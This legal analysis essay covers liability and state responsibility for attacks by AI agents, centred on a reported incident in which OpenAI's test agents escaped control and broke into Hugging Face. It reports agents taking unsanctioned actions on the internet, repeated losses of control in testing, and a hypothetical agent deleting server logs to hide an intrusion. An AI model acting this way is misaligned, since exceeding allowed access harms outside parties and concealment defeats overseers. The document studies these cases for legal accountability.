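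Those two arguments overlap, because people often call an act autonomous when they mean that nobody could have predicted it. AB 316 will probably matter most where a company has no evidence about foreseeability and just blames the software.

LASST has a harder problem because it must prove knowledge, and OpenAI can deny having known about the attack without blaming the AI. According to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*, the complaint alleges that OpenAI disabled safeguards and then supervised its agents poorly, but these allegations suggest carelessness more than knowledge. LASST might do better to rely on the statute's words about causing access. The Ninth Circuit applied the same reasoning to the state law as to the CFAA, but California's courts don't have to follow a federal court's reading of California law.

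LASST was not a victim of the attack either. California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026) reports that the group is suing under the state's unfair competition law and wants an injunction against further unauthorised access. It bases its claim on the staff time and resources it spent on the incident. AB 316 refers to harm "to the plaintiff", so OpenAI could argue that it doesn't protect a group whose computers the agents never touched. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". Hugging Face, which could much more easily show that it was harmed, has said it doesn't plan to sue.

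In November, California filed its own suit against OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges unfair competition and a public nuisance, and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The state says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

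This approach avoids much of the difficulty about intent, because the state can challenge OpenAI's precautions and public statements without proving that anyone meant to hack Hugging Face. The penalties may be modest, though. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* puts them at $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants, so 80 violations would total $400,000. The court could count many more, for example if misleading statements reached many consumers, and an injunction that restricted testing could cost OpenAI far more than the penalties. Neither the penalties nor an injunction would compensate the companies that the agents broke into.

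### Negligence on the Hugging Face facts

A victim seeking compensation would most likely claim negligence. The victim would have to prove that the defendant owed it a duty of care and breached that duty, and that the breach caused a kind of damage the law compensates. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI was the developer, host and operator, so it could not blame a separate company in any of those roles.

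Duty is probably the easiest element to establish. OpenAI created the danger by running agents to measure their hacking ability, and outside companies were the obvious potential victims if the agents reached the internet.

US judges sometimes decide whether a defendant breached its duty by comparing the cost of a precaution, B, with the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the harm, L. Omitting the precaution is careless if B is less than P × L. Suppose that pausing the tests for a week would have cost $300,000, and that continuing carried a 10% chance of an intrusion costing outsiders $5 million. The expected harm is $500,000, so a careful company would have paused.

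Those figures are invented, but the warnings before the attack should raise any estimate of P. OpenAI resumed its tests two days after the July alert. NPR reports that OpenAI has admitted it did not monitor its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

OpenAI could answer that it had meant to keep the agents isolated, that the tests served a safety purpose, and that other developers had made similar mistakes. Common practice is relevant evidence of what is reasonable, but it is not conclusive. In the 1932 US case *The T.J. Hooper*, the court held tugboat owners liable for lacking working radios that would have warned them of a storm, even though few tugs carried them. Earlier escapes by other laboratories' agents also make it harder for any laboratory to argue that a new escape was unforeseeable.

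Causation looks strongest for OpenAI's alleged failure to keep the tests stopped after 5 July. If it had kept them stopped, the attack of 11 to 13 July would almost certainly not have happened. Better monitoring alone might not have prevented the attack, since staff had seen the June alert and let the tests continue.

Hugging Face's own software also had flaws that the agents exploited. In most US states, this could reduce the compensation it receives. If a jury put the loss at $1 million and Hugging Face's share of the fault at 20%, OpenAI would owe $800,000.

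Proving recoverable damage may be the most serious obstacle to a negligence claim. In England and many US states, a claimant usually can't recover a purely financial loss, meaning one that doesn't result from injury or property damage. According to IBTimes UK, the agents accessed five customer datasets, and Hugging Face found no effect on other customer-facing material. The main costs were probably staff time, outside specialists and replacing credentials. A court might class these as purely financial losses, though the rule has exceptions. A victim would have a better case if an agent had destroyed its database.

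The CFAA lets victims sue for the cost of responding to an intrusion if the loss is at least $5,000. But a civil claim under it requires proof of intent, just as a prosecution does. A company in Hugging Face's position could therefore fail to show that OpenAI had the required intent, even though the CFAA covers its loss. A negligence claim would not require intent, but it might not cover the loss.

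Employers are liable for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer wasn't careless. HSF Kramer notes that nobody has tested whether this rule extends to AI agents. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a leading summary of US agency law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) argues that this treatment hurts companies, because they can't claim that their software acted on its own. But it may also help them, because if the agent is only an instrument, it can't commit a wrong for which the company is automatically liable, and the victim has to prove the company's own fault.

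### Other parties a victim could sue

The same four steps give different results when several parties are involved.

| Party | Best argument for the victim | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | It knew the model could hack and chose its safeguards | In a misuse case, a criminal decided to carry out the attack |
| Host | It could read the logs and close the account | It usually has no general duty to prevent a customer's crimes |
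| Operator | It chose the task, the tools and the access | A small business may not have been able to foresee the agent's act |
| Contractor running a test | It built the environment and left a connection open | The developer may have caused or shared the mistake |
| Compute provider or its customer | It left a service open to strangers | It had no part in the attack and may owe outsiders no duty |

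The case against the Modal customer who left an application open to the public is fairly weak. The customer may have been careless, but the agents used its machine only to reach other systems. To hold it liable, a court would have to find that it owed a duty to every company an intruder might attack from there. The case against Modal itself is weaker still, at least if its account of events is right.

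A host in a misuse case has more information but less responsibility for creating the danger. Anthropic could point to how quickly it banned GTG-1002's accounts. A victim could much more easily blame a host that had received a specific warning and left the account open for another month.

A developer that hires a contractor can still be liable. A company usually isn't liable for an independent contractor's negligence, although courts make exceptions for especially dangerous work. A business that a model attacked during one of Irregular's tests would therefore also want to prove that the developer itself had been careless in preparing the test.

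A breached company may itself face claims from customers whose data the intruder exposed. If personal data is involved, UK and EU law normally requires the company to notify a regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, whether a person or an AI agent broke in.

### Claims between defendants and customer terms

A defendant who pays the victim can often recover part of the money from others who share the blame. In The Indian Express, one expert compares this to a homeowner suing a shop over a faulty product and the shop then making a claim against the manufacturer.

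Suppose an agent destroys $1 million of a supplier's property. A court finds the developer 60% at fault and the clinic that used the agent 40% at fault, because the clinic gave the agent far too much access. Under joint and several liability, the supplier can collect the whole sum from either, and whoever pays can claim the other's share. If the clinic is bankrupt, the developer also bears the clinic's $400,000. Some states instead limit each defendant's liability to its own share, so there the supplier would lose the clinic's $400,000.

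Contracts can change this division. Dickinson Wright describes updated commercial terms from an unnamed major AI provider that make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. If the clinic had accepted such terms, they would not bind the supplier, just as an evaluator's contract does not bind a victim. But the clinic might be unable to recover anything from the provider after paying the supplier. The terms might also include an indemnity requiring the clinic to reimburse the provider for anything the provider itself had to pay.

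One argument for such terms is that the customer decides which passwords the agent gets and whether a person approves its actions, and the provider often can't see either. A provider that bore every customer's losses would also have to charge careful customers for the losses of careless ones. But the customer can't inspect how the model was trained or test the model for rare failures, and a small firm usually can't renegotiate a large provider's terms. The terms make more sense for a mistake in the customer's settings than for a defect that affects every customer.

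AB 316 is unlikely to help the clinic much. It prevents the provider from arguing that the AI acted autonomously, but not from arguing that the customer agreed to bear the loss under the provider's terms.

### The EU's product liability rules

EU law will soon give some victims a claim that doesn't require proof of carelessness. The revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) requires member states to have national rules in place by 9 December 2026. The rules apply to products that companies place on the market or put into service after that date. Software, including AI systems, counts as a product even when it runs in the cloud. The claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

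The directive requires courts to consider how a product's ability to learn after its release affects its safety. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Manufacturers have a defence if the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover, although member states can restrict this defence.

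A claimant who presents a plausible claim can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant records. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. This could help victims of AI agents, who often have no access to the model's logs. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely.

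For example, suppose a family in Lyon buys a household agent from a Spanish company, which built it on an American developer's model. While tidying a computer, the agent deletes the family's tax records and photographs. The family can claim the cost of restoring the data from the Spanish company. It can also claim from the American developer if a defect in the model made the agent defective. Neither company can exclude its liability to the family in its terms. If a manufacturer is outside the EU, the family can also claim from its importer or authorised representative in the EU.

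The directive would not help Hugging Face, however. Only people, not companies, can claim, and they can't claim for property used exclusively for professional purposes or for data used professionally. The main model in the attack was also an internal prototype that OpenAI had never placed on the EU market. Business victims in Europe therefore must rely mostly on national negligence law. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a separate proposed directive that would have made fault-based claims over AI easier to prove.

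Free and open-source software is exempt if its author supplies it outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist who publishes a modified model would usually escape liability, but a company that builds the model into a product would not. Someone who substantially modifies a product and then puts it on the market can count as its manufacturer. Depending on which definition of "substantial" applies, the test could be whether the change made the product more dangerous. A company that removed a model's safeguards might therefore be liable even if it used far too little computing power to become a provider under the AI Act's one-third test.

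### Duties under the AI Act

The AI Act regulates conduct and doesn't itself give victims a right to compensation. Developers of general-purpose models must give technical information to companies that build on those models. For the most capable models, developers must also assess and reduce serious risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. HSF Kramer says that whether the Hugging Face attack was a "serious incident" under the Act depends on its consequences. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026.

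EU rules for high-risk AI systems, which include some used to select job applicants, require the supplier to design the system so that it keeps logs and a person can oversee it. The organisation using the system must follow the instructions, assign a competent person to oversee it and keep any logs it controls. If that organisation puts its own name on the system or substantially modifies it, it takes over the supplier's duties. The EU has postponed many of these rules, and they would not usually cover an ordinary coding or shopping agent.

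A breach of the AI Act can help a victim in court. Under the Product Liability Directive, a court presumes that a product is defective if the product does not meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered. National courts may also treat a breach as evidence of negligence. A victim may find it easier to prove that logs are missing, or that nobody was assigned to supervise the system, than to prove a flaw in the model.

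### The AI Agent Accountability Act

US senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026, which would change the US hacking law. MeriTalk reports that the bill has separate tests for operators and developers.

An operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss. A developer would be criminally and civilly liable if it knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could also sue to stop violations.

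The developer test would fit the Hugging Face attack much better than the current CFAA does. OpenAI knew that its agents could hack, because it was measuring that ability. The dispute would be over whether its isolation and monitoring were reasonable safeguards after it had reduced the safeguards in the models. Prosecutors could not use the bill against OpenAI for that attack, though, because the US Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws.

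The operator test is harder to interpret. An agent can't be reckless in the legal sense, so a court would presumably have to judge the operator's conduct. In MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, Hawley explains that users should be liable when they deploy agents "in a reckless way". On that reading, a shop that bought a reputable booking agent and limited its access would face little risk of prosecution, while one that ignored repeated warnings about break-ins could be prosecuted.

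The most serious objection is to the criminal part of the developer test. "Had reason to know" and "reasonable safeguards" are terms from negligence law, and Murphy has spoken of prison for the heads of large AI companies. Participants in a congressional panel described in *Panel* (Keith, 2026) warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent because its agent broke the law. Some criminal statutes accept recklessness or a lower standard, but a prison sentence for an executive who misjudged a safeguard is much harsher than an order to pay the victim. Congress could limit prison to people who knew of a specific danger and ignored it, and use civil liability for ordinary carelessness.

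Almost any capable coding model can also find or exploit some software flaws, so most developers would have reason to know that their agents can hack. A developer's guilt would then depend almost entirely on whether it had "reasonable safeguards". The meaning of that phrase is especially uncertain for open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards. If courts expected safeguards that nobody could remove, the bill would come close to banning the release of capable open weights. Bailey is more generally doubtful about amending the CFAA, because laws of this kind are supposed to be neutral about technology.

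The bill was not yet law when Dickinson Wright discussed it on 9 November, and its prospects are uncertain. President Trump has repeatedly rejected additional AI regulation, and the White House prefers voluntary commitments, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026). Hawley has also introduced the AI LEAD Act with Senator Dick Durbin. It would classify AI systems as products so that injured people could bring product liability claims. A federal court in Florida has already allowed such claims to proceed against the chatbot company Character Technologies, but that was a preliminary decision in one case.

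### Is there a responsibility gap?

Philosophers anticipated this difficulty long before the attacks of 2026. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that we can fairly hold people responsible for a machine only if they have enough control over it, which includes being able to predict what it will do. Neither the maker nor the operator of a machine that learns can always predict its behaviour. Matthias concluded that if such a machine causes harm, there may be nobody we can fairly hold responsible.

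For criminal law, Matthias looks largely right. *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (Mo, Kang et al., 2025) describes two sets of conditions for responsibility. The first, based on intention, requires that a person chose the action freely and actually knew the relevant facts. On the public evidence, nobody at OpenAI meets that test for the attack on Hugging Face. If nobody knowingly did wrong, punishing nobody may be the just result, so this isn't necessarily a defect in the law.

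Under the second set, based on negligence, a person is liable only if they caused the damage and could have foreseen it. Matthias's argument is much weaker here, because the defendant doesn't have to predict exactly what happened. In the 1963 British case *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, workers left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole, and a boy was burned when one fell in and exploded. The House of Lords held the workers' employer liable because burns were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not. OpenAI likewise didn't need to predict the agents' message board or their interest in Hugging Face to foresee that hacking agents might attack someone if they reached the internet.

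People also make many choices before an agent acts. Loris Degioanni, founder of the security company Sysdig, says in Live Science's *'Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it'* that agents start with tasks, credentials, tools and access that people gave them. A court can examine those choices, though they don't prove that the people who made them are to blame for everything that follows.

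*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that AI creates four gaps with different causes. There may be no one to blame, people may be unable to explain what a system did, public bodies may not answer to citizens for their use of AI, and engineers may not understand or accept their duty to prevent harm. Compensation alone doesn't close these gaps. OpenAI could pay Hugging Face in full without telling the public how its staff had handled the June alert. Disclosure duties and public lawsuits address that problem more directly, and a clear rule about who can stop a test gives engineers a duty they can carry out.

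One gap in compensation would remain even if courts applied all these rules well. Suppose a developer tests its agent thoroughly, an operator restricts its access, and the agent still destroys a company's records in a way nobody could have foreseen. Nobody was negligent, and the EU directive excludes business losses. The company therefore bears the cost, as it would if lightning had destroyed its server, even though the developer and the operator both profit from the agent.

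Lawmakers could close this gap by making companies pay regardless of fault, or by requiring insurance. Keith reports that the congressional panel discussed a model based on the Price-Anderson Act, the US insurance and liability scheme for nuclear power. Insurance would be hard to price because the technology changes too quickly for old losses to predict new ones. Different companies' systems may also share a weakness, so one flaw could produce claims against many policyholders in the same week.

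## When is a state responsible for an AI-enabled attack?

A state is responsible for an attack if international law treats the attack as the state's own conduct and the attack breaches an obligation the state owes to another state. Lawyers call the first condition legal attribution. It requires deciding, after investigators have identified the attacker, whether the attacker's relationship with a government was close enough for the attack to count as the state's conduct.

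International law doesn't generally forbid peacetime spying, so proof that China had directed the GTG-1002 espionage campaign would not by itself show that China had broken the law. Chatham House (2026) notes that governments have often publicly blamed other states for cyber operations, but none has explicitly tied such an accusation to a breach of international law. One reason is that states disagree about what rules such as respect for sovereignty require online.

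### The Articles on State Responsibility

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the rules on legal attribution in its *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). These Articles are not a treaty, and the UN General Assembly only took note of them in December 2001, but courts and governments regularly rely on them. *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by Chinese and European lawyers, concludes that the attribution rules reflect customary law, which binds states without a treaty.

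| Article | Whose conduct counts as the state's | Example | What isn't enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | State organs, such as ministries, armed forces and intelligence agencies | A military unit sends an agent against a foreign power grid | An officer's private crime for personal gain |
| 5 | Bodies that national law empowers to exercise governmental authority, when they use it | A security firm with a legal mandate to defend national networks | The same firm's ordinary commercial work |
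| 8 | People or groups acting on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control | Hackers whom an intelligence officer tells to break into a particular ministry | Money, tools, encouragement or a safe haven |
| 11 | Anyone whose conduct the state acknowledges and adopts as its own | A government declares that a hacktivist attack was its own operation | Praise for the attackers |

A state can't escape responsibility by showing that its officials disobeyed orders. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a military cyber officer uses official equipment to disable another country's power grid without permission, and the act is still attributed to the state.

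The same reasoning should cover an AI agent that does more than its military operators intended, provided the law treats the agent as their tool. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous cyber capabilities and international law* recommends treating such systems this way. Chen and colleagues warn that automated systems may obscure the human agency on which state responsibility traditionally depends. But if the law required a human decision at every step, a state could avoid responsibility by leaving more decisions to software.

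Article 11 is hard to satisfy. In 2017, Vladimir Putin spoke of the "theoretical possibility" that patriotic hackers had interfered in US elections. According to Chatham House, such comments alone were probably not enough to make Russia responsible, but an unequivocal endorsement of the hackers as part of a Russian state effort might have been.

### How much control is enough?

Governments that want to hide their involvement tend to use outsiders, so many disputes are about whether article 8 applies. If a state ordered a particular break-in, that order is enough to attribute the break-in to the state. Without an order, the victim has to prove that the state directed or controlled the outsiders, and international courts have used two tests for control.

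The stricter test comes from the International Court of Justice (ICJ), which hears disputes between states. In the 1980s the United States supported the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the court held the US responsible for its own support but not for the contras' abuses, because the evidence did not show that the US had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place. The court applied the same test in the *Bosnian Genocide* case (2007). It found that Serbia had supported the Bosnian Serb forces but had not itself committed the genocide at Srebrenica. It also found that Serbia had broken a separate duty to prevent the genocide.

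For a cyberattack, effective control means the state controls the particular operation from beginning to end and could make it fail. Chen and colleagues give the example of a state that secretly contracts a software company to put malicious code into a popular program, oversees the work and makes sure the program reaches its targets.

The looser test comes from *Tadić* (1999), a case before the international tribunal that tried individuals for crimes in the former Yugoslavia. Under its "overall control" test, a state is responsible for an organised armed group's acts if it finances, trains or equips the group and also helps to plan its activities, even if the state does not direct each operation. The tribunal used the test to decide whether the war in Bosnia was international. In 2007 the ICJ accepted that the test might suit that question but refused to use it for state responsibility.

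Suppose a state pays a rebel army's hacking unit, gives it accounts for AI models and helps to plan its campaign. The unit then uses an AI agent to attack a hospital that nobody from the state had mentioned. The state is responsible for that attack under the overall control test but not under the effective control test.

Supporters of the looser test, overall control, argue that states deliberately keep their involvement just below the threshold of the stricter one. Chatham House adds that the present rules date from a time when proxies mostly depended on states for weapons, whereas hackers can now buy what they need cheaply. That is a good reason to think the rules are out of date, but it doesn't clearly favour overall control. If a gang can rent a capable model with a credit card, a sophisticated attack is weaker evidence that a state helped, and a looser test could make states responsible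 for groups they barely influence. Chen and colleagues think it is too early to say that overall control has become the rule for cyberspace. Many hacker groups are also too loosely organised for the test to cover them.

AI could make proxies less necessary. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (2026) predicts that agents able to run whole cyber operations will reduce the labour cost of attacks and intensify competition between states. An intelligence agency that needs fewer hired hackers can do more of the work in-house. Article 4 would apply to that work, so the victim would not have to prove that the state controlled a proxy, but would still have to prove that the agency used the agents.

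### A hired hacking firm using a commercial model

Suppose a ministry in country A hires a hacking firm, which opens an account with an American host and uses a commercial model to break into the foreign ministry of country B. If A ordered the break-in, it is A's act under article 8, even if the model did nearly all the work. The United States is not responsible merely because the host is American.

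The answer changes if A pays the firm a monthly fee, mentions an interest in B's trade policy and leaves the rest to the firm. Money and suggested targets don't amount to effective control. The overall control test probably wouldn't be met either, because the firm isn't an organised armed group. A can therefore reduce its legal risk by knowing less about what its contractor does. AI agents make this easier because the firm can let an agent choose the targets, in which case there may be no person who chose the victim.

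An agent may also do more than the state ordered. Suppose A told the firm to copy emails, and the agent deleted B's server logs to hide the intrusion and then broke into a bank. If A only gave instructions, it is responsible for acts that were incidental to the job, which probably include deleting the logs, but not for the bank break-in. If A's officers controlled the operation while it was running, A may be responsible for what the agent did as part of that operation, even if the agent ignored a particular order.

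The United States plans to use private firms openly. According to Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations*, a presidential memorandum of August 2026 orders a programme in which authorised firms will conduct cyber operations against foreign criminal groups, under federal control and oversight. The memorandum does not exclude AI agents. Operations under such control would very likely count as conduct of the United States under article 8, and perhaps also under article 5.

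The programme also lets firms treat a group as an ordinary criminal target unless the intelligence agencies show that it is part of a foreign government or "wholly operated" under one's direction. This is risky because a group may have government ties that the agencies can't prove, so a firm could attack another state's intelligence service by mistake. A group might also have carried out only one operation on a government's orders. Under article 8, that operation would be the government's act, but it would not make the whole group an arm of the state.

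### A private developer whose agent acts unasked

Suppose the agents that attacked Hugging Face had instead broken into a French ministry. The US would not be responsible under either control test, because OpenAI is a private company and nothing published suggests that any US official ordered or controlled its tests. Just Security reports that OpenAI and seven other companies agreed in May 2026 to make AI tools available to the Pentagon, including on classified systems, but supplying the government doesn't turn a company's other activities into acts of state. France would have to seek a remedy from OpenAI.

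The result could be different if a public body had run the same test. The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government, so the 19 unsanctioned actions its agents took on the live internet were probably acts of the United Kingdom, even though nobody ordered them. They probably did not breach international law, because a failed attempt to insert code into an open-source project hardly violates another state's rights. But if an agent had shut down a foreign hospital, the UK would have struggled to argue that the agent acted on its own.

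This difference is hard to justify to a victim, who suffers the same harm either way. It exists because the law doesn't hold states responsible for everything people do in their territory. A government that funds or licenses AI developers still has some influence over them, which international law addresses through a separate duty to act against known harm.

### A state-funded cluster rented to strangers

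Suppose a government pays for a large computing cluster, and a 60% state-owned company rents the machines to anyone with a payment card. A stranger rents eight chips and runs an open-weight agent on them to attack a port in another country.

The government's money and majority stake don't make the attack an act of the state. Renting out machines is commercial work, so article 5 doesn't apply either. Even if a ministry ran the cluster directly, only the rental would be an act of the state, and the attack would still be the customer's. The overall control test isn't met, because it requires the state to help with planning as well as supply resources, and here the state didn't know there was a plan.

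Free computing access for a chosen group would look more suspicious than access open to anyone. If officials reserved chips for certain hackers, discussed targets with them and could stop their computing jobs at any time, investigators would have reason to look for evidence that the state ordered the attack. But even then, being able to switch off a machine doesn't by itself amount to controlling what a customer does with it.

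### The duty not to let territory be used for harm

In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel. The ICJ never established who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had not warned the ships. The court said that every state has a duty, which lawyers call due diligence, "not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts that violate other states' rights.

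The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a non-binding study by legal experts, applies this duty to cyber operations. The duty covers operations from or through a state's territory that violate another state's rights and have serious consequences. A state that knows or should know about such an operation must take feasible measures to stop it, but it doesn't have to succeed.

Governments disagree about whether the duty binds them in cyberspace. *Due diligence*, published by the CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia, collects their official positions. Australia, France, Germany, Japan and the African Union are among those that accept a legal duty. The US, the UK, Israel and New Zealand are not convinced that one exists.

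The UK notes that states have called due diligence a voluntary norm in UN reports, which suggests that they don't yet regard it as law. Canada is still studying the question, but says that a voluntary norm doesn't rule out a binding rule on the same subject. Israel objects that due diligence developed largely in environmental law, where a government usually regulates the polluting factory, whereas most of cyberspace is private and decentralised. This objection is convincing for an AI agent running on a home computer, but less so for a large data centre, which a government can license and inspect much as it would a factory.

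Estonia argues that without the duty, states would be defenceless against attacks from abroad if they couldn't prove a government was responsible. This is a strong reason to want such a rule, but it isn't evidence that states have already accepted one.

The disagreement matters less once a victim has complained, because the US, which denies that there is a general legal duty, still says a state notified of harmful activity from its territory "must take reasonable steps" to address it. The main difference is what the victim may do if the state refuses. If the duty is binding, the refusal is itself unlawful, and France and Switzerland say the victim may then take countermeasures.

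### What does a state know about rented compute?

A state usually knows very little about who is renting machines in its territory. The compute provider has the rental records, and its knowledge isn't automatically the government's. In the *Corfu Channel* case, the ICJ said that control over territory doesn't prove that a state knew about everything that happened there.

Norway's position fits rented machines especially well because it applies the duty whether the attacker is in the country or uses the country's infrastructure from abroad. Norway also includes attacks that a state should have known about, and would more readily assume that the state should have known if the attacker used well-known, easily detected malware. By that reasoning, a state would have a good excuse if an AI agent on a busy server carried out the attack and wrote new code for each target. New Zealand thinks any binding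 duty should require actual knowledge.

The state-funded cluster is a harder case. If a ministry runs it and a victim writes to the ministry's abuse desk, the government has probably received notice, even if no minister sees the message. If a private company runs it, the victim may need to write to the government as well. The Netherlands says it could ask another country to shut down the servers used in an attack even if it had not established that a state was responsible. Such a request is much easier to support than an accusation because it requires only an address and a time.

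But a state may be notified too late to stop an attack. The agents' attack on Hugging Face was over in three days, and a complaint sent through a foreign ministry could easily take longer to arrive. A state that acted promptly on such a complaint would have met its duty, even though it prevented none of the harm.

*From Compute to Coercion* proposes that states meet their due diligence duties by regulating compute and cloud providers. Regulations could require providers to identify customers, preserve records, report defined high-risk activity and suspend access in some cases, with stricter requirements where the risk is greater. The duty under international law would remain with the state. The state would learn more and so have more occasions to act, which a government that preferred not to know might dislike. A "should have known" standard partly removes the advantage of ignorance, but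 some governments that accept the duty, including Norway and the Czech Republic, say it doesn't require them to monitor all activity on their networks.

### Countermeasures against the wrong state

A countermeasure is an act that would normally be unlawful but that the law permits in response to another state's breach. For example, a victim state could disable the servers used in an attack. The purpose must be to make the other state stop or repair the harm, the response must be proportionate, and it can't involve force.

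This permission depends on the earlier breach. Suppose country F traces an attack to a server in E, assumes that E's government was behind it and shuts down E's tax system. It later learns that someone unconnected to the government had rented the server. E had committed no breach, so F's response was unlawful, and F is responsible for it even though the mistake was honest.

F has safer options while it is unsure. It can expel diplomats or take other unfriendly but lawful steps, which need no proof of a breach. If E ignored a clear warning, F could respond to that failure instead of accusing E of the attack, provided the due diligence duty is binding. In an emergency, F could also plead necessity, which doesn't require it to identify a responsible state. But F would have to show that its action was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger.

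Automatic retaliation would make mistakes more likely. *Autonomous cyber capabilities and unilateral measures of self-help against malicious cyber operations* finds it highly problematic to use autonomous systems for countermeasures, because they currently seem unable to establish the facts that would make a response lawful. A defensive agent might identify the machine sending an attack, but that machine could be a hospital computer that someone else had hijacked.

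### How much proof do governments need?

International courts have applied different standards of proof, ranging from "more likely than not" to nearly "beyond reasonable doubt". In *Bosnian Genocide*, the ICJ required "fully conclusive" evidence because the accusation was so grave.

Outside court, according to Chen and colleagues, the prevailing view is that the more severe the response, the better the evidence must be. Suppose analysts are 70% sure that state A ordered an attack. That might justify a cautious public statement, but a countermeasure against A would have a 30% chance of hitting a state that hadn't ordered the attack. National positions are vague about how much certainty is needed. Germany asks for "a sufficient level of confidence", and Estonia for reasonable rather than absolute certainty. Brazil warns that the difficulty of attribution is no reason to lower the standard.

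Chen's group disagrees about whether a government may respond to an attack if it has only guessed, correctly, who was responsible. The European lawyers say that international law sets no particular standard of evidence outside court, so the government's risk is that it guesses wrong. Their Chinese colleagues think that a state must reach some threshold of evidence before it acts. The Chinese view would do more to discourage reckless responses, but nobody has defined the threshold, and a state that keeps its evidence secret can always claim to have met it.

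The group also disagrees about evidence that a government obtains unlawfully, for instance by breaking into a rented server abroad. The Chinese team would not let a state base a public accusation on such evidence, while the European team would allow it but still hold the state responsible for the break-in. The ICJ faced a similar problem in *Corfu Channel*, where it condemned Britain's unauthorised minesweeping in Albanian waters but still relied on what the minesweepers had found.

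No state has published a position that the law requires it to disclose its evidence, although Russia says governments should not make public accusations without technical evidence. Keeping evidence secret can protect informants, but it also prevents outsiders from catching an error.

According to Chen and colleagues, current law does not require a state to prove its innocence when its infrastructure is used in an attack. Some writers would impose this requirement because the state has better access to the facts. But that would be unfair to countries with large cloud industries, which would have to disprove involvement whenever a stranger launched an attack from a server rented there.

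### Does AI remove the traces that identify groups?

Analysts often connect attacks by finding the same malicious code, coding habits or foreign-language mistakes in each. AI removes some of these clues. The Lieber Institute's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* (2026) reports on a workshop where experts discussed malware that uses a language model to rewrite itself during an attack. They worried mainly that victims would find it harder to detect. But code that changes for each target also gives analysts less to compare, and two unrelated groups may produce similar code because they use the same model.

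An attacker can also use a model to plant false clues. An attacker who speaks no Russian can ask for code comments in Russian, and they will contain fewer mistakes than the attacker would have made. Analysts should therefore give language and coding style less weight than they once did.

Some evidence of who was behind an attack doesn't depend on who wrote the code. An attacker still needs servers, accounts and money, and has reasons for choosing particular victims. In August 2026, Taiwan reported an AI-assisted attack on government systems and suspected groups linked to China. According to Dream, an Israeli AI company, the AI agents used in the attack ran on open-source software. Such software would not identify China, so the case for a state's involvement would have to rest on other evidence.

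As an attacker's style becomes less useful as evidence, host records and secret intelligence become more important. This favours the United States, where several of the largest hosts are based. Before responding to an attack, another government may have to decide whether to trust an American company's account.

The workshop's participants disagreed about whether existing law was adequate. Some thought it was, because AI changes the scale of cyber operations more than the kinds of harm they cause. Others argued that AI is developing so quickly that lawyers should be ready to revisit their conclusions. The rules on attribution probably don't need rewriting yet, but they rely on victims eventually being able to prove a link to a state, and AI may make such proof rarer.

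### Deterring rivals by threatening their AI projects

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that major powers may soon be able to deter one another from dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state might fear that a rival with superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, would dominate it or lose control of the system. The state would therefore disrupt the rival's project, first by covert sabotage or cyberattack and, as a last resort, by bombing the data centre. A rival that expected this might not start the project.

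*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that such a situation could arise by default, and lists precedents including US and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme and Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's. These cases show that states will sabotage projects they fear, but they are poor evidence that the threat of sabotage deters anyone, because in each case the other side had gone ahead with its project.

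The threat of sabotage can work without perfect attribution. Very large data centres are hard to hide, so a saboteur can find its target. The victim may also be deterred without knowing who disrupted its project, as long as it expects another attempt at the project to fail too. But it has to realise that it was sabotaged. If someone corrupts the training data and the model performs badly, engineers may blame their own mistakes, fix the data and carry on, in which case the sabotage delays the project but doesn't deter anyone.

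Avoiding a wider conflict requires much better attribution. Suppose state A's training run fails, and its analysts put the chance that state B was responsible at 60% and the chance that it was state C at 40%. If A retaliates against B, it has a 40% chance of attacking an innocent state, which may then strike back. C might even have wanted this. The culprit could also be an AI agent that escaped from a private company's test in B without the knowledge of B's government.

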